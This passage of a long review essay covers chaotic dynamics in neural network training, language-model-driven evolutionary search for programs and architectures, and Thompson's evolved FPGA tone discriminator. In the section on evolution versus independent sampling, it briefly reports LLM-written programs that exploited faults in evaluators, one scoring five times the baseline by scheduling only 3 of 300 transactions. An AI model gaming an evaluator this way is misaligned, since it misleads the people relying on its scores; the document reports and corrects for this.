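| 1.0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | alternates forever |
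| 1.1 | 5.40 | 0.12 | 6.46 | moves further and further away |

Each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. The 2 is the curvature of this loss, or how quickly its slope changes. For a quadratic loss with positive curvature *c*, the factor is 1 − ηc, and gradient descent stops converging when η reaches 2/c.

Going past this limit doesn't make a quadratic chaotic, because the weight simply runs off to infinity. Chaos needs a loss with varying curvature, so that large steps can bring the weight back. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, give the example w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has two lowest points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent on this loss follows the rule

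> w_new = w + ηw(1 − w²)

The curvature at both lowest points is 2, so the weight stops settling there when η passes 1. As η rises further, the weight alternates between two values, then four, then eight, and eventually becomes chaotic. The rule can be solved exactly at η = 2. Writing *w* as √2 sin θ turns it into w_new = √2 sin(3θ), so each step triples the angle, whereas the logistic map doubles it. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 3, or about 1.1. Starting from 0.5, the weight goes to 1.25, −0.16, −0.46, −1.19 and −0.21, and never settles.

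### Training at the onset of chaos

In *Chaos-based Learning*, Verschure (1991) proposed raising the learning rate until the error fluctuates chaotically, then lowering it again. On XOR, a network with three hidden neurons became chaotic at a learning rate of about 1.77, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.31. After 1,000 passes through the data, its error was 0.0005, compared with 0.0057 for standard backpropagation. But the standard version used a learning rate of only 0.1, while Verschure's measurements show stable training at rates up to 1.25. A higher but still stable rate might have produced much of the gain without chaos.

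Fazayeli, Wang and Liu (2008), in *Back-propagation with Chaos*, took a similar approach. They started with a learning rate of 5, reduced it by 0.1% at each step and kept every weight within fixed limits. They didn't add a chaotic signal, despite the title. Their small networks had two hidden layers of two to six neurons each. The table shows the average squared error on test data over 100 runs.

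| Dataset | Standard backpropagation | Adaptive learning rate | Levenberg-Marquardt | Large, shrinking learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.470 | 0.414 | 0.385 | 0.327 |
| Breast cancer | 0.288 | 0.174 | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Credit card approval | 0.304 | 0.305 | 0.308 | 0.349 |

The method did best on two datasets and worst on the third, the credit data. That failure looks more like overfitting than all four methods getting stuck, which is what Fazayeli and colleagues suggest, because their method had the lowest training error there, 0.224 compared with about 0.30 for the others. They didn't measure a Lyapunov exponent, test noise of equal size or try the weight limits with an ordinary learning rate. The gains may therefore come from the limits or the shrinking learning rate, not from chaos.

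Jiménez-González and colleagues measured chaos in training by giving copies of a network starting weights that differed by no more than one part in 100 million, then tracking how quickly the copies separated. The network had 64 hidden neurons and 50,890 weights, and they trained it to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. Every step used all the training images, which removed the randomness of drawing small batches, and the learning rate stayed constant. At a learning rate of 10, the gap between copies roughly doubled with each pass through the data for about 30 passes.

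The network reached 90% test accuracy fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5. This was also roughly where almost all starting points began to show exponential separation. At much lower rates, training was smooth but slow, and at 20 the network learned nothing useful. The same pattern appeared in these further tests:

- a network with 83 weights that classified iris flowers
- networks with other neuron formulas or a penalty on large weights
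- a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, although its shortest training time was about 20 times as long
- a small convolutional network with 9,098 weights, for which the target accuracy was 80%
- a network with 789,258 weights on CIFAR-10, for which the target was only 30%

Jiménez-González and colleagues conclude that chaos speeds up training by helping the network explore. But training can be fastest at a learning rate close to the limit of stability even when chaos is impossible. Suppose a quadratic loss has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1. The steep direction becomes unstable at a learning rate of 2/100 = 0.02, and the shallow direction learns slowly at any rate below that. The best compromise is 2/(100 + 1), or about 0.0198, which is just below the limit. At this rate, the error in both weights shrinks by 2% per step. At 0.01, the error in the shallow direction shrinks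 by only 1% per step, and at 0.0201, the error in the steep direction grows.

In the MNIST experiment, training was already slightly chaotic at the best learning rate, so the quadratic doesn't fully explain the result. But the fact that training was fastest near the onset of chaos doesn't show that chaos caused the speed. A useful test would replace the chaotic part of the movement with random movement of the same size.

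It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary training. Jiménez-González and colleagues left mini-batches, dropout, other training methods and changing learning rates for later work. Most of their further tests started with weights drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With 784 inputs per neuron, weights that large push many neurons' outputs to an extreme, where their slopes are tiny. An unusually large learning rate may have helped partly by compensating for these starting weights.

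### Sensitivity at ordinary learning rates

*Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* (Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf, 2022) argues that training is chaotic even at ordinary learning rates. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. The paper uses "chaotic" to mean only that nearby networks move apart, a weaker condition than chaos in the full mathematical sense.

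When two networks differ slightly, one training step multiplies the gap between them along each direction of constant curvature *c* by 1 − η*c*, where η is the learning rate. The gap grows if *c* is above 2/η, as in the overshooting example, or if *c* is negative, which means the loss bends downwards like the top of a hill. Two networks on either side of the top move apart however small the learning rate is, and they may settle in different valleys without any chaos in the usual sense.

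Herrmann and colleagues trained a network with 20 hidden neurons and a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits and clothes. At every step, they calculated the curvature in all directions and removed the part of the update that lay in "chaotic" directions. This left the networks stuck at a much lower accuracy. When the removal started after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, learning slowed down from that point. Removing the part of the update that lay in all directions of positive curvature did little harm.

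During most of training, almost no directions had curvature above 2/η. The experiment therefore removed directions of negative curvature, where the slope gets steeper as the network moves downhill and the loss can still fall a long way. This shows that training needs these directions, but not that the sensitivity that comes with them helps. The sensitivity may be only a side effect of moving downhill along them.

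The exponential separation happened mainly early in training. Later, slightly different networks kept drifting apart, but much more slowly, even after their accuracy had stopped improving. The experiments had to use small networks because calculating every curvature at every step takes so much computation.

### The boundary between order and chaos

Another line of research treats a network's layers as steps in time. It compares the signals that two almost identical images produce after each layer of an untrained network. If the difference shrinks from layer to layer, the network is "ordered", and eventually every image produces the same signal. If small differences grow, the network is "chaotic", and almost identical images end up producing unrelated signals.

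Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated where the boundary lies for very wide networks with random weights. Each weight comes from a bell curve with variance s²/N, where N is the number of inputs to the neuron. The squared difference between two nearly identical signals changes in each layer by the factor

> χ = s² × the average of (the slope of the neuron's response)²

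The average covers the typical inputs neurons receive once the signal's size has stabilised. The network is ordered if χ is below 1 and chaotic if χ is above 1. If the network has no biases and uses the common tanh response, which flattens out for large inputs, the boundary is at s = 1.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz et al., 2017) showed that the same factor, χ, also multiplies the squared gradient at each layer during backpropagation. At χ = 0.9, only about 0.5% of the squared gradient remains after 50 layers, so the early layers hardly learn. At χ = 1.1, it grows about 117-fold over the same 50 layers, and training becomes unstable. On the ordered side, a signal typically survives for −1/ln χ layers, which is about 9 layers at χ = 0.9 and 99 at χ = 0.99, with no limit at χ = 1. In the paper's experiments, networks could train only if their depth was no more than a few times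 this distance, so very deep networks had to start close to the boundary. Dropout removed the boundary and limited the depth at which networks could train.

The theory may also help explain why Jiménez-González and colleagues' network with two hidden layers trained so slowly. The neurons in its second hidden layer had 32 inputs and weights with a variance of about 1, so s² was about 32, which is far into the chaotic region. Their network is too small for the theory to apply exactly, and they didn't test this explanation.

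### What this means for architecture search

Adding chaos to training and raising the learning rate both search for weights while the architecture stays fixed. Chen and Aihara's method also keeps the weights fixed and searches only for neuron outputs. The boundary between order and chaos can help in choosing a design, because χ depends on how the neurons respond as well as on the size of the starting weights. A search could calculate χ before training and discard designs that signals can't pass through.

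Some searches already score untrained networks in a related way. TE-NAS (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) combines measures of how easily a network should train and how complicated its functions can be. AZ-NAS (Lee and Ham, 2024) combines four scores, one of which favours networks that pass gradients back without enlarging or shrinking them. That score is close to requiring χ = 1. Neither search needs a chaotic sequence to calculate its scores.

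Like other proxies, such a score is better at ruling out bad designs than at finding the best one. Many architectures can reach χ = 1 with the right scale of starting weights, and the condition doesn't indicate which will be most accurate. Shortcut connections that skip layers also help signals survive, so the boundary matters less for designs that have them.

An architecture search could still use chaotic training to evaluate candidate designs. If each candidate trained faster, the search could test more designs for the same money. However, the random seed already affects a design's score, and chaotic training could increase that effect by amplifying tiny differences in the starting weights. The increase may be small, since Herrmann and colleagues found that networks often performed similarly even after their weights had moved apart. But they used ordinary learning rates and did not test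 whether the ranking of different architectures stayed the same.

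## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

Regularized evolution mutates networks without using any knowledge of what the operations do. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to make the changes instead. The model reads a program and writes an altered version. Because a network's architecture can be written as code, a language model can make changes to it that nobody listed in advance.

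### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can pick from a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. The language model writes a program that builds a set of points, and a small validation program checks that the set obeys the rule and counts the points. According to the review *Materials science in the era of large language models*, the model is then given the best programs so far and combines parts of them into new ones. Language models often make plausible mistakes, but the evaluator catches them here, so each mistake wastes only one attempt.

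FunSearch evolves a single function. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can evolve entire codebases. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes a loop with these steps:

1. A database stores earlier programs and their scores.
2. A prompt sampler uses some of these programs to write a prompt.
3. A language model responds with a new program. The fast Gemini Flash supplies many ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies deeper ones.
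4. Evaluators run the program and score it.
5. The program goes into the database, where an evolutionary algorithm decides which programs will appear in future prompts.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes that algorithm as a combination of MAP-Elites and island models. Both are older ways of preserving variety, which is also the purpose of species in NEAT. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by some property and keeps the best one in each cell. If the property is length, a 40-line program that scores 70 can survive even if a hundred longer programs score 80. An island model runs several populations mostly separately, so one successful family can't take over all of them.

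### A faster way to train Gemini

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel in the code that trains Gemini. A kernel is a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. According to the company, this made the kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster needs about 19% less time, so the two figures are consistent if this kernel originally took up about 5% of training time. Outsiders would need Gemini's training code to check the company's figures.

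A faster kernel is easy to evaluate because it has to return the same results as the old one, and the speedup can be timed directly. The edit also left Gemini's architecture unchanged, because it only altered how the chips carry out a calculation.

The company reports similar success in mathematics, where evaluators can also check answers exactly. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, it made 15 mutations that rewrote much of an optimization program, including its loss function and starting weights.

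### One edit to a network

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) records every change that an agent made to an image classifier. An agent is a language model that can use tools, and this one could edit code, start training jobs and read the results. The classifier was an unusual transformer whose attention mixes information only between channels (the different features a layer computes), not between positions in the image.

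The agent's first change added a feedforward layer to every block of the network. In simplified form, a block originally computed

> x_new = x + attention(x)

and the edit added a second step,

> x_final = x_new + W₂ f(W₁ x_new)

where W₁ and W₂ are new matrices of weights and f is the fixed formula inside each neuron.

To make a change like this, the agent read its research log, wrote down why the change should help, edited the code and checked that the network stayed within its size limit. It then submitted a training job and stopped. When the job finished, the agent read the accuracy from the training log. The feedforward layer had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.4 percentage points, from 69.7% to about 91.1%, so the agent kept the new code as the starting point for the next experiment. If accuracy had fallen, it would have restored the old code, whereas AlphaEvolve could have kept both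 versions in its database.

A blind search would have had to assemble the new step from two matrix multiplications, the formula f and an addition. This could take millions of attempts if no part helped without the others, as with the four-instruction program in the comparison with random search. The agent needed only one attempt, because this combination appears many times in a language model's training data.

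That is also the weakness of the example. Nearly every transformer has feedforward layers, and this one had started without them, so the agent made a useful addition but didn't invent anything. Safdar and Saadeldin likewise conclude that the agent selected and adapted published ideas.

### The next hundred experiments

The agent carried on for about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours, testing roughly a hundred changes one at a time. The feedforward layer accounted for 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. The table shows how quickly the remaining gains shrank.

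| CIFAR-10 experiments | Share of changes kept | Average gain per kept change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 67% | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 71% | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 21% | 0.17 points |
| 43–67, with access to research papers | 38% | 0.19 points |

Some of the later gains may have been luck. Changing the random seed can easily move accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 points. The agent never proposed repeating experiments with different seeds, although its instructions listed this as an option. A loop that keeps every improvement and never retests it will collect lucky results. Regularized evolution avoids this by discarding the oldest designs.

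Safdar and Saadeldin credit access to research papers with ending the agent's long unproductive stretch. The share of proposals that changed the network's code, and not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%. But they had also changed the instructions at that point to allow code changes, which alone could explain much of the increase.

The researchers then moved the agent to harder datasets, where some earlier findings reversed. Blending pairs of training images had lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The agent retuned such settings only after the researchers told it to. On ImageNet, it kept two of the 18 changes it tried and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, with a network that had 20% more weights. It repeatedly wrote that it should try a fundamentally different operation, then proposed another variation on the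 same block.

Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the rule that decides which changes to keep, because a search that always continues from its single best design easily gets stuck. The agent could have returned to a rejected design, but it never did. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one run of one agent, with no run under a different rule for comparison.

### Searching for linear attention

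Several larger projects have searched for better forms of linear attention. In a standard language model, attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 2 million for 2,000. Linear attention instead stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, usually a matrix, and updates it once per token. Doubling the text therefore only doubles the work, but the memory can't hold everything.

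Designs differ mainly in how they update the memory. DeltaNet, a common baseline, calculates what the memory returns for an input and then corrects the error. If the memory returns 3 and the right value is 5, DeltaNet changes the memory so that it returns a value closer to 5 or exactly 5.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used their ASI-Arch system to run 1,773 experiments on linear attention. They report that it found 105 state-of-the-art designs, and that the best one's gain over DeltaNet was nearly three times that of Mamba2, which human researchers designed. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a later system for the same problem, reports Mamba2's gain as 0.34 points. If Xu and colleagues used a similar measure, their best design gained about one point over DeltaNet.

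"Nearly three times" therefore sounds more impressive than the gain itself. The paper's original title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, was also grander, and later work cites the paper by that title. AlphaGo is the program that beat one of the world's best Go players.

A one-point gain could also be partly luck, because it is the best result from so many experiments. If all 1,773 designs were equally good and training noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the luckiest design would still score about one point above the average. Retraining the winner with new seeds would show how much of its lead was real. The number of winning designs is not strong evidence either, because designs that descend from one another may share the same useful idea.

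Checking that designs obey the rules matters too. *ASI-Evolve* tests whether a design can use later tokens when it predicts earlier ones, because a network that does so scores well without learning to predict.

### A team of sixteen agents

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used 16 agents to search for designs. All ran on GPT-6 Astra, but each received a profile of a different scientific field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a design, two others reviewed it, and another wrote the code. A design could take at most 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2). Sixty-three designs reached the final stage, in which the system trained a network with about 150 million weights for each design and scored it on predicting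 text, answering common-sense questions and finding information in a long text.

Every agent had one turn at first. After that, the next turn went to the agent with the highest value of

> A = r + c √(ln T / N)

Here r is the agent's average reward, N is its number of turns, T is the whole team's number of turns, and c sets how strongly the rule favours agents with few turns. Recent turns count more than old ones. The reward is the amount by which a design beat the team's previous best, or zero if it didn't.

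Suppose c is 0.5 and the team has had 40 turns. An agent with an average reward of 0.2 over eight turns gets a value of 0.2 + 0.5 × √(3.69/8) = 0.54. An agent with an average of 0.05 from a single turn gets 1.01, so it goes next. After several turns without success, its value will drop and another agent will go next. The rule resembles the choice of parents in ordinary evolution, except that it chooses which agent proposes the next change.

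The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), came from a series of edits by different agents. The first edit gave GDN2 a second memory, a vector that supplies the same general context whatever the network is looking up. Later edits changed what the vector represented and how large its corrections were. One version corrected the matrix memory before the vector, which improved text prediction but worsened the other two scores. Another agent then reversed the order, so the vector is corrected first. If the two memories together are off by 2, the vector might now correct 1.2 and leave 0.8 for the matrix.

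The search reached CFDN through a version that was worse in some respects. Under Safdar and Saadeldin's rule, their agent would normally have returned to the previous champion after such a result, but Liu and colleagues' agents could continue from any earlier design.

The table compares CFDN with its starting point at two sizes. Liu and colleagues trained both designs with the same amount of computation.

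| Test | GDN2, 150 million weights | CFDN, 150 million weights | GDN2, 1.3 billion weights | CFDN, 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding planted facts | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |
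| Finding facts in real text | not tested | not tested | 32.52% | 33.41% |

CFDN was better on every test at the larger size, which is good evidence that the search found a real improvement. But the improvement is smaller than the search scores suggested. During the search, the score on a quick version of the planted-facts test rose from 28.9% to 50.0%. On the full test the gain was four points, and at the larger size it was 0.4 points. The lead also shrinks against two older designs that beat GDN2 on common-sense questions, with CFDN only 0.6 points ahead of the better one.

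The choice of score affected which designs the search found. When Liu and colleagues scored designs only on text prediction, the winner had a much better LAMBADA perplexity, 46.40, but did worse than CFDN on WikiText, common-sense questions and planted facts.

They also changed the team to see which parts mattered. CFDN's overall search score was 1.04, on a scale where GDN2 scores zero. The best design scored 0.54 when the agents had no scientific profiles, 0.56 when they lost their private notes after each round, and 0.76 when they simply took turns. These differences are large, but each compares only two runs. Repeated runs of the same team could also differ a lot, so the ranking of these features is uncertain.

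The search took less computation than testing its result. Training one network at the larger size took about as much computation as training 58 at the smaller size, so checking CFDN alone took nearly as much as training all 63 candidates.

### Do leading models use these designs?

Google DeepMind says in a May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), that AlphaEvolve has helped improve "neural network building blocks" and the design of the company's AI chips. It also says the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving the model's quality. AlphaEvolve is known to have sped up Gemini's training, but the update doesn't name any architecture that AlphaEvolve found and Gemini uses. That omission is weak evidence about whether such an architecture exists, because companies publish little about the architectures of their leading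 models.

### Language models repeat familiar designs

A language model's knowledge can also narrow a search. In *LLM-NAS*, Zhu, Zhang and Huang (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to propose image classifiers that were both accurate and fast from a benchmark of 15,625 designs. The model kept suggesting similar, familiar ones. Asking it for a range of speeds and showing it earlier results helped, but its suggestions still left gaps.

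Zhu and colleagues then divided the search space into six parts by the number of large convolutions in a design, and searched each part separately. This is close to MAP-Elites, because a simple, fast design no longer has to compete with a slow, accurate one. They measured the results by hypervolume, which is higher when the designs offer better combinations of accuracy and speed. The table shows averages for CIFAR-100.

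| Version of the search | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Language model with six separate parts | 0.978 |
| Ordinary mutation with six separate parts | 0.843 |
| Language model without separate parts | 0.516 |

The language model helped only when the search was divided into separate parts, which forced it to look everywhere. Without that division, it did much worse than ordinary mutation did with it. There was no test of ordinary mutation without the division, so we can't tell whether language models need it more than ordinary mutation does. The measure also favours variety, and repetition might do less harm in a search for one highly accurate network.

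A language model can also write sensible-looking code for a network that trains badly. *SAGE-NAS*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that language models miss properties such as how gradients flow through the layers. Its system therefore adds a separate evaluator that predicts performance from the network's layout and from quick measurements similar in kind to χ. The system also keeps a map of the designs it has tried, to direct the search towards neglected areas.

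### Does the evolution still matter?

If the language model supplies most of the good ideas, asking it for many independent programs might work as well as evolution. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, tested this on five tasks with three evolutionary strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). They ran each strategy 40 times per task, with 200 programs per run. For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

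Studies usually give evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes the program to be edited and others from the archive, so each attempt uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent attempt. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts.

The table shows how much better the best evolved program was than the best independent one. Each range covers the three strategies. Oved and colleagues had first removed programs that exploited faults in the evaluators, including one that scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions.

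| Task | Equal programs, GPT-5 mini | Equal tokens, GPT-5 mini | Equal tokens, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloud data transfer | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
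| Placing models on GPUs | 0% | 0% | 6% to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution clearly helped only on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution helped there because a good arrangement can improve through a long series of edits. On the other tasks, fresh attempts did almost as well as evolution.

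They describe evolution's advantage as often "an accounting artifact", but their results only partly support this. Averaged over the 15 combinations of task and strategy, the advantage was 9% with equal programs and 7% with equal tokens. Once they had removed the faulty winner, most of the advantage was therefore missing even under the usual comparison with equal programs. Counting tokens also hardly changed the ranking of the three strategies, although AdaEvolve, which used the most tokens per program, fell from second to third on the Heilbronn problem. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution was well ahead on most combinations even with equal tokens. The comparison also stopped while evolution was still improving and sampling had largely levelled off, so evolution's advantage would probably grow in longer runs.

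For architecture search, the number of programs is the more useful comparison. Liu and colleagues trained each candidate on about 13.5 billion tokens, so using another 20,000 tokens to write a better proposal would add almost nothing to the total compute. An evolutionary search is worthwhile if it reduces the number of networks that need training, even by a little. But none of the five tasks involved training a network, so the size of that reduction is unknown.

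### A better search or a better model?

A well-designed search can make up for a weaker language model. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) sent about 90% of edits to small models and used a larger one only for occasional attempts at a completely different approach. The search began with deliberately varied programs, including some poor ones, and used MAP-Elites to preserve the variety. It beat the best published results on six of seven computer-systems tasks, and on most of them it did so for between a third and a seventh of the cost.

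That comparison used different models, but Tanveer also ran four search systems with the same small model and 750 evaluations each. On transaction scheduling, LEVI scored 67.6 and OpenEvolve scored 59.9. Starting from varied programs made the biggest difference. Without this, the score on a task about renting cheap computers fell from 50.2 to 42.3, hardly better than no search.

The larger model helped on only some tasks. In distributing work among GPUs, LEVI scored 63.9 with it and 57.2 without it, because the small model never found certain kinds of solution. On transaction scheduling, LEVI scored slightly higher without the larger model. Tanveer warns that LEVI saves money on language models by running more evaluations, which may be a bad trade when each evaluation means training a network for hours.

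Farahbakhsh and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave a powerful model more control. In AgentDiscover, an agent searches a database of earlier attempts, runs its own experiments and decides what to try next, rather than seeing only programs chosen by a fixed algorithm. They cite a comparison of 30 fixed strategies by Gupta and colleagues (2026), which found none that reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems.

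With Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 100 candidates, AgentDiscover matched or beat three fixed strategies on all 11 of the study's systems and mathematics tasks. It also matched or beat CORAL, another system in which agents direct the search. The table adds Tanveer's results for the five tasks that both studies used.

| Task | Best of three fixed strategies | AgentDiscover | LEVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing work among GPUs | 0.146 | 0.153 | 0.1523 |
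| Placing models on GPUs | 26.26 | 26.26 | 26.26 |
| Ordering tables for a language model | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.7985 |
| Transaction scheduling | 3,984 | 4,651 | 4,464 |
| Cloud data transfer (lower is better) | 623.5 | 618.0 | 578.1 |

LEVI did better than AgentDiscover on two tasks, worse on one, and almost the same on the others, despite using small models for most edits. The comparison isn't controlled, because the budgets differed and the evaluators may have differed too, since Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected faults in several. The cloud-transfer result needs particular care because Oved and colleagues found that its evaluator could accept plans with understated costs. Still, the results give little reason to think that either a clever fixed search or a powerful agent is always better.

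AgentDiscover also periodically replaces its agent with a fresh one that can read the database but has none of the old agent's train of thought. Replacing the agent after a long stretch without progress made an improvement more likely. Liu and colleagues found that their agents did worse after losing their private notes. The two results may be compatible, because AgentDiscover's agents write down lessons for their successors. Discarding a stalled line of reasoning may help, as long as the search keeps a good record of what happened.

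Neither Tanveer nor Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested architecture search, and the main AgentDiscover results come from single runs. AgentDiscover also doesn't show that evolution is unnecessary, because some agents may have chosen an evolutionary search themselves. Its database makes MAP-Elites available as a single query, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues haven't analysed which strategies the agents used.

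## Can hardware be evolved, and can its designers explain it?

The searches described so far score a design by running code. A search can also design an electronic circuit and score it by measuring the physical circuit. The score then depends on everything that affects the circuit, including its temperature and nearby equipment, even if the people running the search didn't consider these factors.

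### A circuit without a clock

The best-known experiment of this kind took place at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire by changing the bits in its memory. He used a corner of the chip containing 10 × 10 cells. Each cell can apply a simple logical operation, such as AND, to signals from its neighbours, and can also pass signals on. Each cell's settings take up 18 bits, so 1,800 bits describe the whole circuit, and there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible configurations.

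The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally count the ticks of a clock or time the signal with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds and one of the slower tone a million. Many people thought 100 such cells could not distinguish the tones on their own.

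The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. The equipment loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage. Leaving out a constant factor, the score was

> fitness = |k₁A − k₂B|

A is the total for the 1 kHz bursts and B is the total for the 10 kHz bursts. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so either tone could produce the high output. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the search failed without this correction. The equipment measured the two tones slightly differently, so a circuit that only copied its input to its output earned a small score, and the search never progressed beyond such circuits. Thompson chose the constants so that copying scored zero. An earlier evaluator, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, also failed because small improvements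 did not raise the score.

Each new generation consisted of an unchanged copy of the best string and 49 offspring. Crossover occurred in 70% of cases, and mutation changed an average of 2.7 bits per string. Each candidate took five seconds to test, so 5,000 generations took about two weeks. The table shows how the best circuit changed.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | always 5 volts |
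| 220 | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | low for 1 kHz, high with rapid glitches for 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | correct apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | no visible errors |

Some of the intermediate circuits produced waveforms that would look absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is an amplifier that spends most of its time at one of two extremes, called 0 and 1. Digital designers follow rules that give every signal time to reach an extreme before anything depends on it. Thompson's experiment did not enforce those rules, so the cells formed an analogue system whose voltages could vary continuously.

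### Which cells did the circuit need?

About half of the cells and wires had no path to the output, so Thompson could rule them out by tracing connections. For the rest, he used a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and kept it fixed unless the score dropped. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, but fixing several of them together clearly made the circuit worse. Thompson tested those by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He concluded that the circuit used only 32 cells.

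He also found a few cells that mattered even though no connection led from them to the output. Fixing one in the top left corner had only a small effect, such as unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed, but fixing another at the bottom right severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

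The circuit evolved at a chip temperature of 31 °C, give or take 5 °C, and worked perfectly throughout that range. At 43 °C, with a 60-watt light bulb near the chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on physical properties that change with temperature.

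Thompson then loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. To make future circuits more robust, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that depended on the quirks of one chip would score badly.

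### What the retellings get wrong

Davidson's *New Scientist* article *Creatures from Primordial Silicon* (1997) introduced the work to a wide audience under the line "A lean, mean machine that nobody understands". Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a typical later version, says that the circuit used 37 logic gates, five of which had no connection to the rest, and that disabling any one of those five left the circuit unable to tell the tones apart.

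Thompson's paper gives 32 cells, and the two figures may count the unconnected cells differently, since 37 minus five is 32. The claim about disabling the unconnected cells is exaggerated, because most of them had only a small effect. Damn Interesting also says that the circuit did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. That is correct, since a later test found worse performance on another chip, but the original paper reports only moving the circuit within one chip. Within two years, "nobody understands" was no longer a fair description.

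### How much can be explained?

By 1999, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell had worked out most of the mechanism. They first drew the circuit as an ordinary logic diagram. The diagram was only approximate, but it showed that a high input breaks every feedback loop in two of the circuit's three parts, while the third part holds the output steady. The whole circuit stops changing within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high.

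Experiments then showed that the circuit responds to how long its input stays high, which is 50 microseconds per cycle for the 10 kHz tone and 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone. When the input drops, the following happens:

1. The first part starts to oscillate. Its behaviour in the first 100 nanoseconds depends on how long the input has just been high.
2. The other two parts convert this difference into a high or low output, within about 200 nanoseconds of the drop.
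3. The third part keeps the output steady, even while the rest of the circuit continues to oscillate.

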